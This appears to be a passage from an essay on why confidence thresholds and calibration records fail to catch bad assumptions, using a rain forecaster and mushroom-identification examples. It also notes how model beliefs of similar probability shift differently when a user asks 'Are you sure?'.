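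The threshold is no better at catching a bad assumption behind a credence. The rain forecaster gives a credence of 1 to the claim that, in the long run, rain is no more common after rainy days than after dry ones. That claim passes every threshold below 1, and so does any coherent forecaster's belief that its sequential forecasts will prove calibrated. Raising the threshold makes the system abstain on claims with modest, well-tested credences while it still accepts these certainties. A model's credence also doesn't show whether it would survive a user asking "Are you sure?", since Dies and colleagues found that beliefs with nearly the same probability moved differently.

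Storing counts next to credences would help with the two mushroom sources, and testing forecasts separately on days after rain would expose the rain forecaster's mistake. But a record of 899 right answers about common mushrooms adds little support to a claim about a rare one, for the same reason that guaranteed error rates fail when the questions change.
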